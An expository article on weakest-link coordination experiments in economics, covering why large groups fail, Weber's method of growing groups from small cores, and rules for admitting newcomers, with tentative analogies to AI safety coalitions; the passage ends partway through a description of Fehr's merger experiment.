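# Growing large cooperative groups from small cores: weakest-link experiments and AI safety coalitions

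## The weakest-link game and why large groups fail in it

A weakest-link game, or minimum-effort game, is a game in which each player's earnings rise with the lowest effort in the group and fall with the player's own effort. Economists use it to study coordination, in which people would all gain by making the same choice but must choose without knowing what the others will do. The pattern is common in ordinary work. An assembly line moves at the speed of its slowest worker, an aircraft cannot leave until the last ground crew has finished, and hackers usually enter a computer network through a poorly protected machine. In the laboratory, pairs mostly do well, but groups that start with eight or more members have nearly always ended at the worst available equilibrium, although every member would have earned more at a better one.

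Coalitions of AI companies or governments may face a similar problem when they try to raise safety standards together, if the least careful developer largely determines the risk they all bear. This comparison is an inference, because the experiments mostly involve students playing for modest cash payments, and none involve AI. How far it holds depends on why large groups fail, and the game is simple enough to work that out in full.

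### The island of Anarchia and the payoffs

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, brought weakest-link problems into economics. Economists had usually treated the supply of a public good (one that everybody enjoys, such as flood protection) as the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer considered other rules, including a best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts, and the weakest-link rule, under which only the smallest does. His example is an imaginary island called Anarchia, which has no government. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) describes how each citizen owns a wedge of the island and builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The land is flat, so if the sea comes over any one dike it floods the whole island, and a citizen who pays to build higher than the lowest dike gets no extra protection.

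In the laboratory version, effort is a whole number from 1 to 7, and in each period a player earns

a × minimum − b × own effort + c

Here the minimum is the lowest effort that any member chooses, a is the return on each unit of the minimum, b is the cost of each unit of one's own effort, and c is a constant that raises all payoffs equally. The return is larger than the cost, and both are positive. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, whose design most later experimenters copied, set a at $0.20, b at $0.10 and c at $0.60. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used the same game with every payoff $0.40 lower, which amounts to a c of $0.20. His players saw these amounts, in dollars:

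| Own effort | Minimum 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | | | | | | |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | | | | | |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | | | | |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | | | |
| 5 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | | |
| 6 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | |
| 7 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Each player earns $0.90 if all choose 7 and $0.30 if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 while the others choose 1 loses $0.30.

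Suppose everyone in a group chooses the same effort, say 4, and earns $0.60. A member who goes up to 5 pays ten cents more while the minimum stays at 4, and so earns $0.50. A member who goes down to 3 saves ten cents but loses twenty by lowering the minimum, and also earns $0.50. Because nobody gains by changing alone, this outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and the same is true at each of the seven effort levels. Unequal efforts are never an equilibrium, because anyone above the minimum could save money by cutting back. The game therefore has seven equilibria, leaving aside strategies in which players randomise, and all players rank them in the same order. The one at 7 is the efficient equilibrium. A group that settles at a lower level suffers a coordination failure.

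In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium and needs outside support, such as punishment. In the weakest-link game, by contrast, a player who is sure that the others will choose 7 also wants to choose 7, because shirking lowers the shirker's own payoff along with everyone else's. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, therefore expected free riding to be lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule, and their sequential experiments strongly confirmed this. A different difficulty arises when all players must choose at the same time.

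### How much trust the efficient choice requires

Weber attributes the difficulty to strategic uncertainty, which means that players don't know what the others will do, even when everyone knows the rules and payoffs. Everyone may see that 7 is best for all and still doubt that everyone will choose it. One player who acts on that doubt by choosing a lower number brings down the minimum, so anyone who suspects that another player has doubts has reason to choose a lower number too.

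The effect of group size follows from a short calculation on Weber's payoffs. Suppose players can choose only 7 or 1. Choosing 1 earns $0.30 for certain. Choosing 7 earns $0.90 if all the others choose 7 and loses $0.30 if anyone chooses 1. If p is the chance that all the others choose 7, the expected payoff from choosing 7 is 0.90p − 0.30(1 − p), or 1.20p − 0.30, which equals the certain $0.30 when p is one half. With other payoffs, the threshold is b/a, the cost of a unit of effort divided by its return.

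That threshold is the same for a pair and for a crowd, but each person in a crowd must be far more likely to choose 7 for the group to meet it. If players decide independently, and each of the other n − 1 players chooses 7 with probability q, then they all choose 7 with probability q^(n − 1). For this to reach one half, q must be at least 0.5^(1/(n − 1)).

| Group size | Trust needed in each other player | Chance that all others choose 7 if each does so with probability 0.90 |
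|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 0.09 |

A player who thinks each of the others has a 90 percent chance of choosing 7 should therefore choose 7 in a group of up to seven and 1 in any larger group. In a group of 12, choosing 7 has an expected payoff of about $0.08 for this player, while choosing 1 guarantees $0.30.

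The two-option version leaves out the efforts from 2 to 6, but including them changes little. Each additional step of effort costs ten cents and returns twenty if everyone else goes at least as far, so it is worth taking as long as the chance of that is at least even. The assumption that people choose independently is stronger. People who share a reason for confidence, such as having watched the same group succeed, do not waver independently, so the chance that all of them choose 7 may be much higher than the product of their individual chances.

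Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, discusses a related idea, risk dominance, which selects the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure of one another. With these proportions of cost to return, it selects neither equilibrium in a two-person, two-option game, but it selects the low one in large groups. *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of minimum-effort coordination games* (2016) points out that the list of equilibria does not change with the number of players. Any explanation of the size effect therefore has to add something to the game, such as players' doubts about each other or, in other models, random noise in their choices.

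### Pairs against groups of 14 to 16

Van Huyck and colleagues ran the game with undergraduates at Texas A&M University in groups of 14 to 16. The players could not communicate. After each period the experimenters announced the minimum and, in most sessions, nothing else about the others' choices. A student could earn between about $6 and $35 in a typical two-hour session, depending on how the group played.

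The first choices were fairly high. Crawford reports that 31 percent of the 107 players chose 7, 32 percent chose 5, and only 2 percent chose 1. About 72 percent chose 5 or more, but the chance that 15 players drawn at random from such a population would all choose that high is under 1 percent. After the third period the minimum was 1 in all seven groups, and within ten periods 72 percent of the players were choosing 1.

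Confusion about the rules does not explain this. Van Huyck and colleagues next made effort free by setting b to zero, which also lowers the trust threshold to zero. 84 percent of the players chose 7 immediately, and 96 percent did so by the fifth period. When effort cost money again, only a quarter of the players started at 7, more than a third started at 1, and within five periods 84 percent were at 1. The recent run of high effort did not prevent this decline, perhaps because the players had learned nothing from it about what the others would do when effort cost money.

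Some of the same people then played in pairs, at the original payoffs, after their large groups had failed. When partners stayed together, 12 of the 14 pairs reached the efficient equilibrium, even though about a quarter of the players in these pairs opened with 1. When partners changed every period, efforts drifted without a clear trend. So pairs succeeded not only because each player had fewer people to trust, but also because each had a lasting partner they could influence. Crawford observes that a member of a pair who is at the minimum knows there is a good chance that they alone set it, and tends to raise their effort. In the large groups, a single player was alone at the minimum in just 10 of the first 70 periods, so one member trying harder usually made no visible difference.

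Crawford also shows how small doubts add up over time. Suppose 14 players are above the current minimum and each has a small, independent chance of dropping below it in the next period. If that chance is 1 percent, the minimum has a 13 percent chance of falling. If it is 5 percent, the minimum has a 51 percent chance of falling. Raising the minimum is much harder, because every player at the minimum has to move up in the same period and nobody else can drop to that level or below. In the first part of the experiment, the minimum fell in 9 of the 13 periods in which it still could. Over all 102 large-group periods with costly effort, it rose once.

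### Minima by group size

Weber collected the minima that groups had reached by the fifth period in several experiments of this type. Each row gives the share of groups at each minimum.

| Group size | Number of groups | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 4% | 0% | 11% | 15% | 15% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
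| 8 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Much of the decline in coordination comes with the third player. The share of groups at 7 drops from 86 to 18 percent, while the trust each player needs in each of the others rises only from 0.50 to 0.71. Only 14 groups in the table have eight or more members, but all 14 were at 1. Weber adds that groups whose minimum had fallen to 1 could not raise it afterwards.

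Later experiments found exceptions. Riedl and colleagues sometimes saw efficient coordination in ordinary groups of eight, though never in groups of 24, and play in both sizes moved towards the inefficient equilibria over time. They also cite a study in which Danish participants did better than usual in groups of up to six, with mixed results in groups of nine. In the other direction, even pairs may fail if effort costs enough or partners keep changing. The effect of cost follows from the threshold, since a player whose effort costs nine tenths of its return needs to be 90 percent sure that a single partner will make the effort too.

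The obvious remedies have had limited success. Riedl and colleagues report that lowering the cost of effort or raising the rewards improved coordination in groups of four but did not make it fully efficient. Communication and leadership worked in very small groups and gave mixed results in somewhat larger ones. Weber likewise notes that large groups find coordination difficult even when their members can talk, which is discouraging for coalitions because their members usually can.

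Group size alone does not explain the failure, however. Van Huyck and colleagues ran a companion experiment in which groups of nine were paid according to the median effort, so one low choice could do little harm. According to Crawford, the median never moved from its starting value in any of the 27 runs. Nine people can therefore maintain the standard they start with, unless a single low choice determines the result for everyone.

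### Ten players and eighty

All of these groups are much smaller than a market or an industry. *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues, 2023, *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*) tests whether groups of ten are a guide to much larger ones. In the working-paper version (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues, 2020), 1,246 participants in linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia played 50 paid periods in groups of 10 or of 78 to 90.

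Their game is a bank run. Participants each hold a deposit of one unit and decide at the same time whether to withdraw it or wait. Each receives 2 if everyone waits and 1 if everyone withdraws. Someone who withdraws while most others wait receives 1.54 in one version and 1.33 in another, and each withdrawal reduces what remains for those who wait. Waiting is the better choice as long as fewer than 30 percent of depositors withdraw in the 1.54 version, or fewer than half in the 1.33 version. If too many withdraw, the bank runs out of money and those who waited get nothing.

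Like the weakest-link game, the bank-run game has a good but risky equilibrium and a poor but safe one, but it takes more people to spoil the good one. A single player who chooses 1 sets the minimum for everybody in a weakest-link game, while a single nervous depositor among eighty costs the others almost nothing. One might therefore expect large groups to do better in the bank-run game.

With the wide margin, in the 1.33 version, all six small groups and all four large ones settled on waiting. With the narrow margin, all eight large groups ended in a run. Of the twelve groups of ten, five settled on waiting, five ended in a run, and two followed the random public forecasts that the experimenters displayed each period. None of the standard criteria for choosing between equilibria that Arifovic and colleagues examined had predicted any difference between groups of ten and groups of eighty.

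In the first paid period, the share of withdrawals was statistically the same in large and small groups. One period later, 18 percent of the members of large groups switched from waiting to withdrawing, against 10 percent in small groups. Arifovic and colleagues offer two explanations, though they did not design the experiment to separate them. The first is that people may feel less sure of a large group. In a questionnaire afterwards, between 16 and 22 percent of members of the large groups in the narrow-margin version said their strategy was to withdraw at first because it was safer, while hardly anyone in the small groups did. The second is that each member of a small group has more influence. A single person who goes back to waiting can tip a group of ten across the threshold, and the others will notice, but one person cannot do this in a group of eighty.

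The evidence is thin, with four large groups in each treatment, but it is a reason for caution about assuming that what worked among eight or twelve players will work in a much larger group. It is equally a reason to doubt that large groups must fail, since eighty strangers coordinated well when nearly half of them could drop out before the rest would have done better to drop out too.

Outside the laboratory, some firms and communities far larger than any of these groups do coordinate, and Weber tries to explain how. He observes that few of them began at their current size. In his experiment, several groups that grew from two members to twelve kept their minimum above 1.

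## Weber's experiment: growing a group from two to twelve

Two people who keep playing together usually settle on 7, so a third person who has watched them has good reason to expect 7 again. If the third also chooses 7, a fourth can watch three people succeed, and the group can keep growing this way. Weber set out this method of growing large groups slowly in his doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Interdependence in organizations and laboratory groups* (2000), and his 2006 article reports the main experiment. The starting pair is the core of the group, and a player who joins later is an entrant.

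### How the sessions ran

In each session, Weber numbered 12 students from 1 to 12. He read the instructions aloud, asked the students a few questions to check that they understood the payoffs, and paid them in cash at the end. He told them they were writing a joint report and that each number from 1 to 7 stood for the time they contributed to their own section. An earlier experiment by Weber and others had found that people played the same way with or without this story.

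In five control sessions, all 12 students played together for all 12 periods. In the other 12 sessions, the group grew from 2 members to 12 over 22 periods. Participants 1 and 2 played alone for the first five or six periods, and the others joined on a schedule that everyone had received at the beginning. Weber used three schedules. Players always joined one at a time, except in the schedule he used for eight sessions, where the last two joined together. Groups stayed at three members for two to four periods, but from the seventh member on, a new player joined every period until the group was complete.

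The growing sessions differed in what entrants knew. In nine of them, students who had not yet joined sat in the same room and saw every minimum that Weber wrote on the board. These minima were common knowledge among the existing members and the informed entrants, meaning that everyone knew them, knew that the others knew them, and so on. In the other three sessions, later players waited in another room and heard nothing about earlier minima, and everybody knew this too.

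In each period the players wrote their numbers on slips of paper. Weber announced only the minimum, let the players work out their earnings, and wiped the board before the next period. Waiting students earned a fixed amount per period. Weber kept this amount hidden in an envelope at the front of the room until the end, because knowing it might have steered players toward a particular number.

Students who were waiting to join could not affect the minimum. This is easy to arrange in a laboratory, but it would be impossible on Hirshleifer's island, where two neighbours with high dikes still get flooded if the other ten build low ones. Growing a group from a core therefore works only if the core's members can benefit from their own high minimum before everyone else joins.

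### A model of entry

Weber designed the experiment around a model of how people adjust to one another, which he adapted from one that Vincent Crawford published in 1995. Each player has an inclination, which need not be a whole number, and chooses the whole number nearest to it. In the first period

inclination = shared belief + random term

The shared belief does not depend on the size of the group. The random term differs from player to player and follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Its variance measures strategic uncertainty. From the second period on

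inclination = (1 − β) × own last choice + β × last minimum + random term

where β lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly players move towards the last minimum. The variance shrinks by a constant proportion each period, because players who share more experience have less doubt about one another.

No player's last choice can be below the group's last minimum, so apart from the random term, each player either lowers their choice or repeats it. The minimum rises only if the random terms raise the choice of every player at the minimum. A group's first minimum therefore matters a great deal, and small groups have an advantage because fewer players might choose a low number.

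An informed entrant begins with the choice that they would have made in a first period and then adjusts it once:

inclination = (1 − β) × first-period choice + β × last minimum + random term

An uninformed entrant has no minimum to adjust to and so makes a first-period choice. The model also assumes that such an entrant raises the variance for everyone in the group, because the existing members cannot predict the entrant's choice.

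Suppose, for illustration, that β is two thirds, a pair has settled on 7, every entrant would have chosen 4 without any information, and the random terms are all zero. An uninformed entrant immediately lowers the minimum to 4. An informed entrant's inclination is one third of 4 plus two thirds of 7, which is 6, so the minimum falls to 6 and the others drop to 6 in the next period. A second informed entrant, who joins in that same period, has an inclination of 5.33 and lowers the minimum to 5. A third has an inclination of 4.67, which rounds to 5, so the minimum stays at 5. In this example, information slows the decline and then stops it, but the group does not return to 7.

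In an unpublished 2005 paper, which the 2006 article summarises, Weber proved two theorems about the model. The first is that a group that starts small and grows by adding only informed entrants has stochastically higher choices and minima in every period than a group that is at the final size from the start. This means its choices and minima are at least as likely to be at or above any given level. The second is that, when two groups both add only informed entrants, choices and minima are stochastically higher in the one that grows more slowly. To count as slower, a group must start smaller, never be the larger of the two, and never add more people than the other in any period.

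The reasoning is similar in both cases. The smaller group tends to have a higher first minimum. It keeps this lead because its members never adjust downwards faster than the larger group's members, their random variation is never greater, and there are never more of them who might choose a lower number. This argument doesn't hold when uninformed entrants join, because they increase the variation, and a grown group may then lose its lead.

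Both theorems only compare grown groups with fixed ones, so a grown group may do better and still decline. A group can lock in above 1 only if the random variation shrinks to zero.

### Results by session

In all five control sessions, the minimum never rose above 4 and fell to 1. Of the twelve pairs that began the growing sessions, eleven had a minimum of 7 for at least two periods in a row before anyone joined them. The other pair, in session 7, coordinated on 6.

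The next table shows the growing groups' average minimum in each range of sizes. The last column instead gives the minimum in the first period with all 12 players.

| Session | Entrants | Size 2 | Size 3 | Sizes 4–6 | Sizes 7–11 | Size 12 | First period at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | informed | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | informed | 6.3 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 3 | informed | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1 |
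| 4 | informed | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 5 | informed | 6.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 6 | informed | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 7 | informed | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 8 | informed | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 7 |
| 9 | informed | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7 |
| 10 | uninformed | 5.8 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 11 | uninformed | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
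| 12 | uninformed | 5.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

Three of the nine informed groups, in sessions 4, 8 and 9, kept a minimum of 7 throughout their growth and for at least two periods with all 12 members. According to Weber, no previous experiment with this game had produced such a result. Session 2 similarly maintained a lower minimum as it grew. Its minimum fell to 5 while the group was small and stayed there until the last period, so none of its later entrants first chose below 5.

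The other informed groups declined in different ways. Session 1 lost ground gradually. Session 3 held a minimum of 5 with nine members and dropped to 1 when the tenth joined. Session 5 was still at 7 with six members, fell to 4 or lower with the seventh, and stayed at 3 or above until it finished growing. Session 7 reached its full size at 4 but spent most of its remaining time at 1. Sessions 1, 3 and 6 were at 1 by the time they had 12 members. Even the informed groups that ended at 1 did better than ordinary large groups for a while, since all of them stayed above 1 up to a size of at least nine.

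Growth did not help when entrants did not know the group's history. All three uninformed groups had fallen below 7 by the time they had four members, and to 1 by the time they had eight. In session 12, the pair had coordinated on 7, but after one uninformed entrant joined, the minimum was 1 in every period with three players.

In each uninformed session, at least six of the ten entrants chose a number below 7 the first time they played, so no single person was responsible for the failure. If each entrant independently had a 40 percent chance of choosing 7, the chance that all ten would do so is about 1 in 10,000. By the same arithmetic, for a third of informed groups to get through ten entries at 7, each entrant has to choose 7 about 90 percent of the time, even if the existing members always choose 7. With equally reliable entrants, only about 9 percent of groups would still be at 7 after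 growing to 24 members. The real figure could be higher, because a longer record of success may reassure later entrants, or lower, because there are more people to worry about in a larger group.

If these results carry over to a coalition of AI companies, a newcomer would need to know what the existing members had done, and the members would need to know that the newcomer knew it. This is an inference, since the experiment did not involve AI.

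### How strong the comparison is

Weber compared the conditions using each group's fourth period with 12 members, the latest such period for which he had data from every session.

| Condition | Minima in the fourth period at size 12 | Mean choice | Players choosing 7 | Players choosing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 3.18 | 5% | 22% |
| Informed entrants | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 | 3.89 | 30% | 31% |
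| Uninformed entrants | 1, 1, 1 | 1.02 | 0% | 97% |

The informed groups were the most divided. Nearly a third of their members chose 7 and nearly a third chose 1, because some groups had kept choosing high numbers and others had fallen to low ones. Hardly any of the groups were therefore close to the average.

If each player's choice counts as a separate observation, the mean choice is significantly higher in the informed groups than in the control groups, with a p-value of about 0.02. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the conditions had no effect. Weber acknowledges that this result overstates the evidence, because 12 people who have reacted to the same minima do not make independent choices. He repeated the comparison with one observation per session, using a test that ranks the minima. The p-value was just under 0.10 when he compared the informed sessions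 with the control sessions, and just under 0.07 when he compared them with the uninformed ones. Neither meets the usual standard of 0.05. Both come from one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, and two-tailed tests would roughly double the p-values.

Weber describes the test by session as extremely conservative, and the choice of period also biases the comparison against the grown groups. By its fourth period at full size, a grown group had played for about 20 periods and had plenty of time to fall to 1 if it was failing, while a control group had played for only four. The one control group still at 4 in that period later fell to 1.

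Results from other laboratories strengthen the case. Three of Weber's nine informed groups were at 7, compared with none of his five control groups and none of the 14 groups of eight or more in the earlier experiments. If the three successes were distributed at random among these 28 groups, all three would be in informed groups about 2.6 percent of the time. This is only a rough guide, since the groups differed in size and the experimenters did not all use the same procedures.

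It is less clear how long the success lasts. The grown groups played only four or five periods at full size, and in sessions 2, 4, 5 and 8 the minimum dropped in one of the last two periods. Weber attributes this to a common tendency for people to change their choices when an experiment is about to end. He may well be right, but only the session 9 group kept a minimum of 7 to the end.

The comparison between informed and uninformed entrants is imperfect because their sessions differed in other ways. Weber added the three uninformed sessions later, at the suggestion of two reviewers, and ran them all at Carnegie Mellon University. Players in these sessions could tell who was joining, because entrants came in from another room. In the informed sessions, everyone, including those waiting, handed in a slip every period so that nobody could see who was playing. The location probably does not explain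 the difference in results, because Weber ran sessions 8 and 9 at Carnegie Mellon on the same schedule with informed entrants, and both kept a minimum of 7 throughout their growth. But informed entrants had also watched the game for up to 18 periods, and they may have learned more from this than the past minima.

### Expecting the minimum to fall

Across the 12 growing sessions, the minimum fell 34 times, and 24 of those falls coincided with an increase in group size. Another six came after the group had reached 12 members, three came before it had started to grow, and one came during a pause in growth. Weber found no significant difference in this pattern between informed and uninformed groups.

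According to the schedules, one or more players joined on 112 occasions, and the minimum fell on 21 percent of them. On 44 other occasions during growth, the group began another period without a newcomer, and the minimum fell on 2 percent of those. This comparison somewhat overstates how stable groups are between entries, because most of the periods without a newcomer occurred when groups had only three members. Still, it suggests that groups of this size are fairly stable between entries and that the minimum is at risk mainly when players join.

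An entrant may cause such a fall by choosing a low number, but existing members may also cause it by expecting a fall and lowering their own choices. In session 1 the minimum fell by one as the group began to grow, and the players came to treat this as a rule. Several of them later lowered their choices in anticipation of the next drop. Nobody had proposed the rule, and it made everyone poorer, but once enough players believed in it, each had good reason to follow it. Weber calls this a higher-order precedent. The players had learned how the minimum would change when the group grew, whereas people usually learn from past play what level to expect.

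A similar precedent appeared in one of the sessions in Weber's unpublished paper. In that group the minimum fell whenever somebody joined and rose by exactly one in every period when nobody did. In the later periods all 12 players followed this pattern exactly. The rises are more surprising than the falls, because van Huyck and colleagues' large groups had rarely managed one. Weber's model does not allow for this behaviour, since its players move up only by chance. The 12 players could not talk to each other, but they repeatedly moved up together because they all expected the rise.

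The first few entries may therefore matter more for the expectations they create than for their immediate effect on the minimum. If the minimum holds when the third and fourth members join, the players have some reason to think that entry is harmless, but if it falls both times, they may come to expect it to fall again. Weber did not test this directly, and his evidence is limited to patterns he noticed afterwards in two sessions.

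### How fast to grow

Weber's second theorem implies that slower growth works better, but his three schedules were too similar to test this. His unpublished paper offers some evidence from four sessions, in each of which one participant acted as manager and decided when to add players. All four managers at first added players too quickly, and the minimum dropped. Two of them then started over and grew their groups more slowly, and these groups reached 12 members with minima of 6 and 7.

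Four sessions are too few to establish a success rate, especially since the managers who started over had learned from their mistake, and their players presumably had too. But all four managers made the same mistake. Weber concludes that people who decide how fast a group should grow may not see the need to go slowly. He also suggests that a fixed timetable is a poor way to manage growth, and that it may be better to add people only once the group meets some condition. For example, a manager could require the group's minimum to stay at 7 for several periods in a row, which would have kept session 1 from adding members while its minimum was falling.

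Weber notes that his main experiment doesn't show how to help a group that is already large and stuck at a low minimum. The two recoveries bear on this problem. Ordinary large groups whose minimum had fallen to 1 did not recover, whereas these managers got their groups to a high minimum after an early failure. But the managers could decide who played, which members of most groups cannot do.

In a later experiment, *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014) deliberately varied the speed of growth in a different game, a public-good game, in which members decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits the whole group. Larger groups could earn more, but only if their members continued to cooperate. Slow growth led to more cooperation and higher welfare than fast growth, for both original members and entrants. The result does not confirm Weber's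 theorem, because each person in a public-good game is tempted to let the others contribute, which is not the main difficulty in a weakest-link game. But it makes it less likely that the benefit of slow growth is limited to one game.

### Later assessments

In *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) surveyed the laboratory evidence on coordination failure and listed slow growth among many methods that improve coordination, along with cheaper effort, longer play and various kinds of communication. They describe Weber's result as a precedent that carries over from one game to the next. When a group adds a member, it is technically playing a new game, because one more person can lower the minimum. The players have to decide whether their old experience still applies. Adding one informed player is a much smaller change than the switch from free to costly effort, after which coordination collapsed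 in van Huyck and colleagues' groups. Devetag and Ortmann concluded from the literature as a whole that coordination failure is probably the exception, both inside and outside the laboratory, although they complained that researchers had paid little attention to whether their results applied outside it.

Five years later Riedl and colleagues were more sceptical. In their reading, slow growth reliably gives groups of up to nine members something better than the worst outcome but rarely the best one, and only about a third of groups were ever fully efficient at a size of 12. They add that stable, fully efficient outcomes are almost unknown in groups of more than seven. This is compatible with Devetag and Ortmann's view, because they asked what improves coordination, while Riedl and colleagues asked what makes it complete. For a group whose safety depends on its least careful member, complete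 coordination seems the more relevant standard.

The one-third success rate comes from nine sessions, which are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 70 percent. More sessions would narrow this range, but a limited search of work published up to October 2026 found no independent replication of the experiment. The economics index EconPapers listed 169 citations of Weber in March 2025, so a lack of interest does not explain the lack of a replication. Weber has made his data public, so others can check his calculations, but this does not add to the nine sessions.

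Researchers have instead changed the design, including where the newcomers come from. Weber's entrants had never played the game, so they brought no bad experience of it. *Maintaining efficiency while integrating entrants from lower-performing groups* describes a harder case, in which people join an efficient group from an inefficient one.

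## Admitting newcomers from groups that failed

Weber's informed entrants had each watched only one group, and it had started well. Someone who comes from a group stuck at the lowest effort level, 1, has learned that trying harder costs money and changes nothing. A group that keeps growing will eventually have to admit such people. They are a harder test of slow growth because they may expect low effort from others, and the existing members, or incumbents, may expect low effort from them.

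### What each side expects

Weber's model of entry gives an idea of how much a bad history could matter. In the earlier example, informed entrants who would otherwise have chosen 4 brought the minimum down from 7 to 5. Suppose instead that each entrant comes from a group at 1 and would otherwise choose 1. Weber did not apply his model to this case, but the arithmetic is the same. The first entrant to a group at 7 has an inclination of one third of 1 plus two thirds of 7, which is 5. If others follow one per period, the minimum falls to 4, then 3, then 2, where it stays. The group loses nearly all of its success after four entrants, even though each knows its history and moves two thirds of the way from 1 to its current minimum.

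This may be too pessimistic, because people who choose to change groups usually have a reason. With Weber's payoffs, a player in a group at 1 earns $0.30. If this player joins a group at 7 and keeps choosing 1, they still earn $0.30, and everyone who chose 7 loses $0.30. Moving therefore pays only for someone who intends to choose a higher number. Incumbents who worked this out would trust a volunteer more than someone an experimenter had assigned to them. Inferring people's plans from a choice they have already made is called forward induction. But *The Persistence of "Bad" Precedents and the Need for Communication* (Fehr, 2011) describes the experimental evidence for it as inconclusive, so a group would be unwise to rely on it.

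### Entry quotas and entry exams

Timothy Salmon and Roberto Weber studied this kind of voluntary movement in *Maintaining efficiency while integrating entrants from lower-performing groups* (*Economic Journal*, 2017). They first created an efficient group and an inefficient one in a coordination game whose equilibria all players rank in the same order. Another version of the paper, *Maintaining efficiency while integrating entrants from lower-performing environments*, describes letting these two groups arise from the players' own choices. Salmon and Weber then let people move into the efficient group under different rules. One treatment left movement unrestricted, another set a quota of one entrant per period, and a third required people to pass an entry exam. Two more treatments combined the quota and the exam in different ways to help explain why each worked.

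Salmon and Weber found that the quota and the exam both maintained efficient coordination, but for different reasons. Both rules apply to entrants, but they may work partly by changing how incumbents behave.

A calculation using the payoffs from Weber's 2006 experiment, not Salmon and Weber's data, shows how this could happen. Suppose players can choose only 7 or 1 and the incumbents trust each other completely. Each incumbent should then choose 7 if there is at least a 50% chance that all of the current period's entrants will too.

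| Entrants in one period | Chance that all choose 7 if each is 80% likely to | Chance if each is 95% likely to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.77 |

Suppose incumbents think each entrant is 80 percent likely to choose 7. They should keep choosing 7 when up to three people join, but switch to 1 when four or five do. The minimum then falls even if every entrant intended to choose 7. A quota of one entrant per period is enough to prevent this, because it limits how many uncertain newcomers the incumbents face at once. An exam could prevent it without a quota. If the exam raises the incumbents' confidence in each entrant to 95 percent, five can join together without giving the incumbents a reason to lower their effort.

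A quota does not make entrants more reliable. If each of five entrants has an 80 percent chance of choosing 7, the chance that all five do so is 33 percent, whether they arrive together or one at a time. But a group may recover more easily from a single bad choice when entrants arrive separately. A lone entrant who chooses a low number is the only player at the minimum and can raise it without anyone's help, as members of van Huyck and colleagues' pairs often did. If four entrants choose low numbers together, all four have to move up in the same period. Even a lone entrant can succeed in raising the minimum only if the incumbents have been patient enough not to lower their own choices in the meantime.

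A person may pass an exam that tests understanding and still not act on what they know. This matters less in a weakest-link game than in most others, because anyone who expects the rest to choose 7 also wants to choose 7. A pass may therefore be reassuring in such a game, even though it doesn't bind the candidate. It would be much less reassuring in a coalition whose members could gain by secretly lowering their standards. Such a coalition would probably need evidence of a candidate's conduct as well as their knowledge, and the incumbents might want a say in who joins. *Accepting the Newcomer* (Baier and Struwe, 2024) examines these last two possibilities, asking whether information and voting shape cooperation within groups.

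### Merging groups of three into groups of six

Quotas and exams are designed for newcomers who arrive individually. When two companies merge, everyone arrives at once, and the people who must work together may have had no say. Knez and Camerer (1994) modeled a merger by combining pairs of small groups in a weakest-link game with seven effort levels. According to Fehr, 80 percent of the combined groups ended at the lowest equilibrium. Fehr's own experiment also tested whether players foresee this problem and whether talking helps.

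Fehr recruited 204 students at the Technical University of Berlin in 2008 and 2009. They first played ten periods in groups of three, choosing an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. In each period a player earned, in points,

200 − 5 × own effort + 8 × minimum

Each player therefore earned 320 if all three chose 40 and 200 if all three chose 0. Effort costs five eighths of its return, so choosing 40 has a higher expected payoff than choosing 0 only if a player is more than 62.5 percent sure that all the others will choose 40. The threshold in Weber's experiment was 50 percent.

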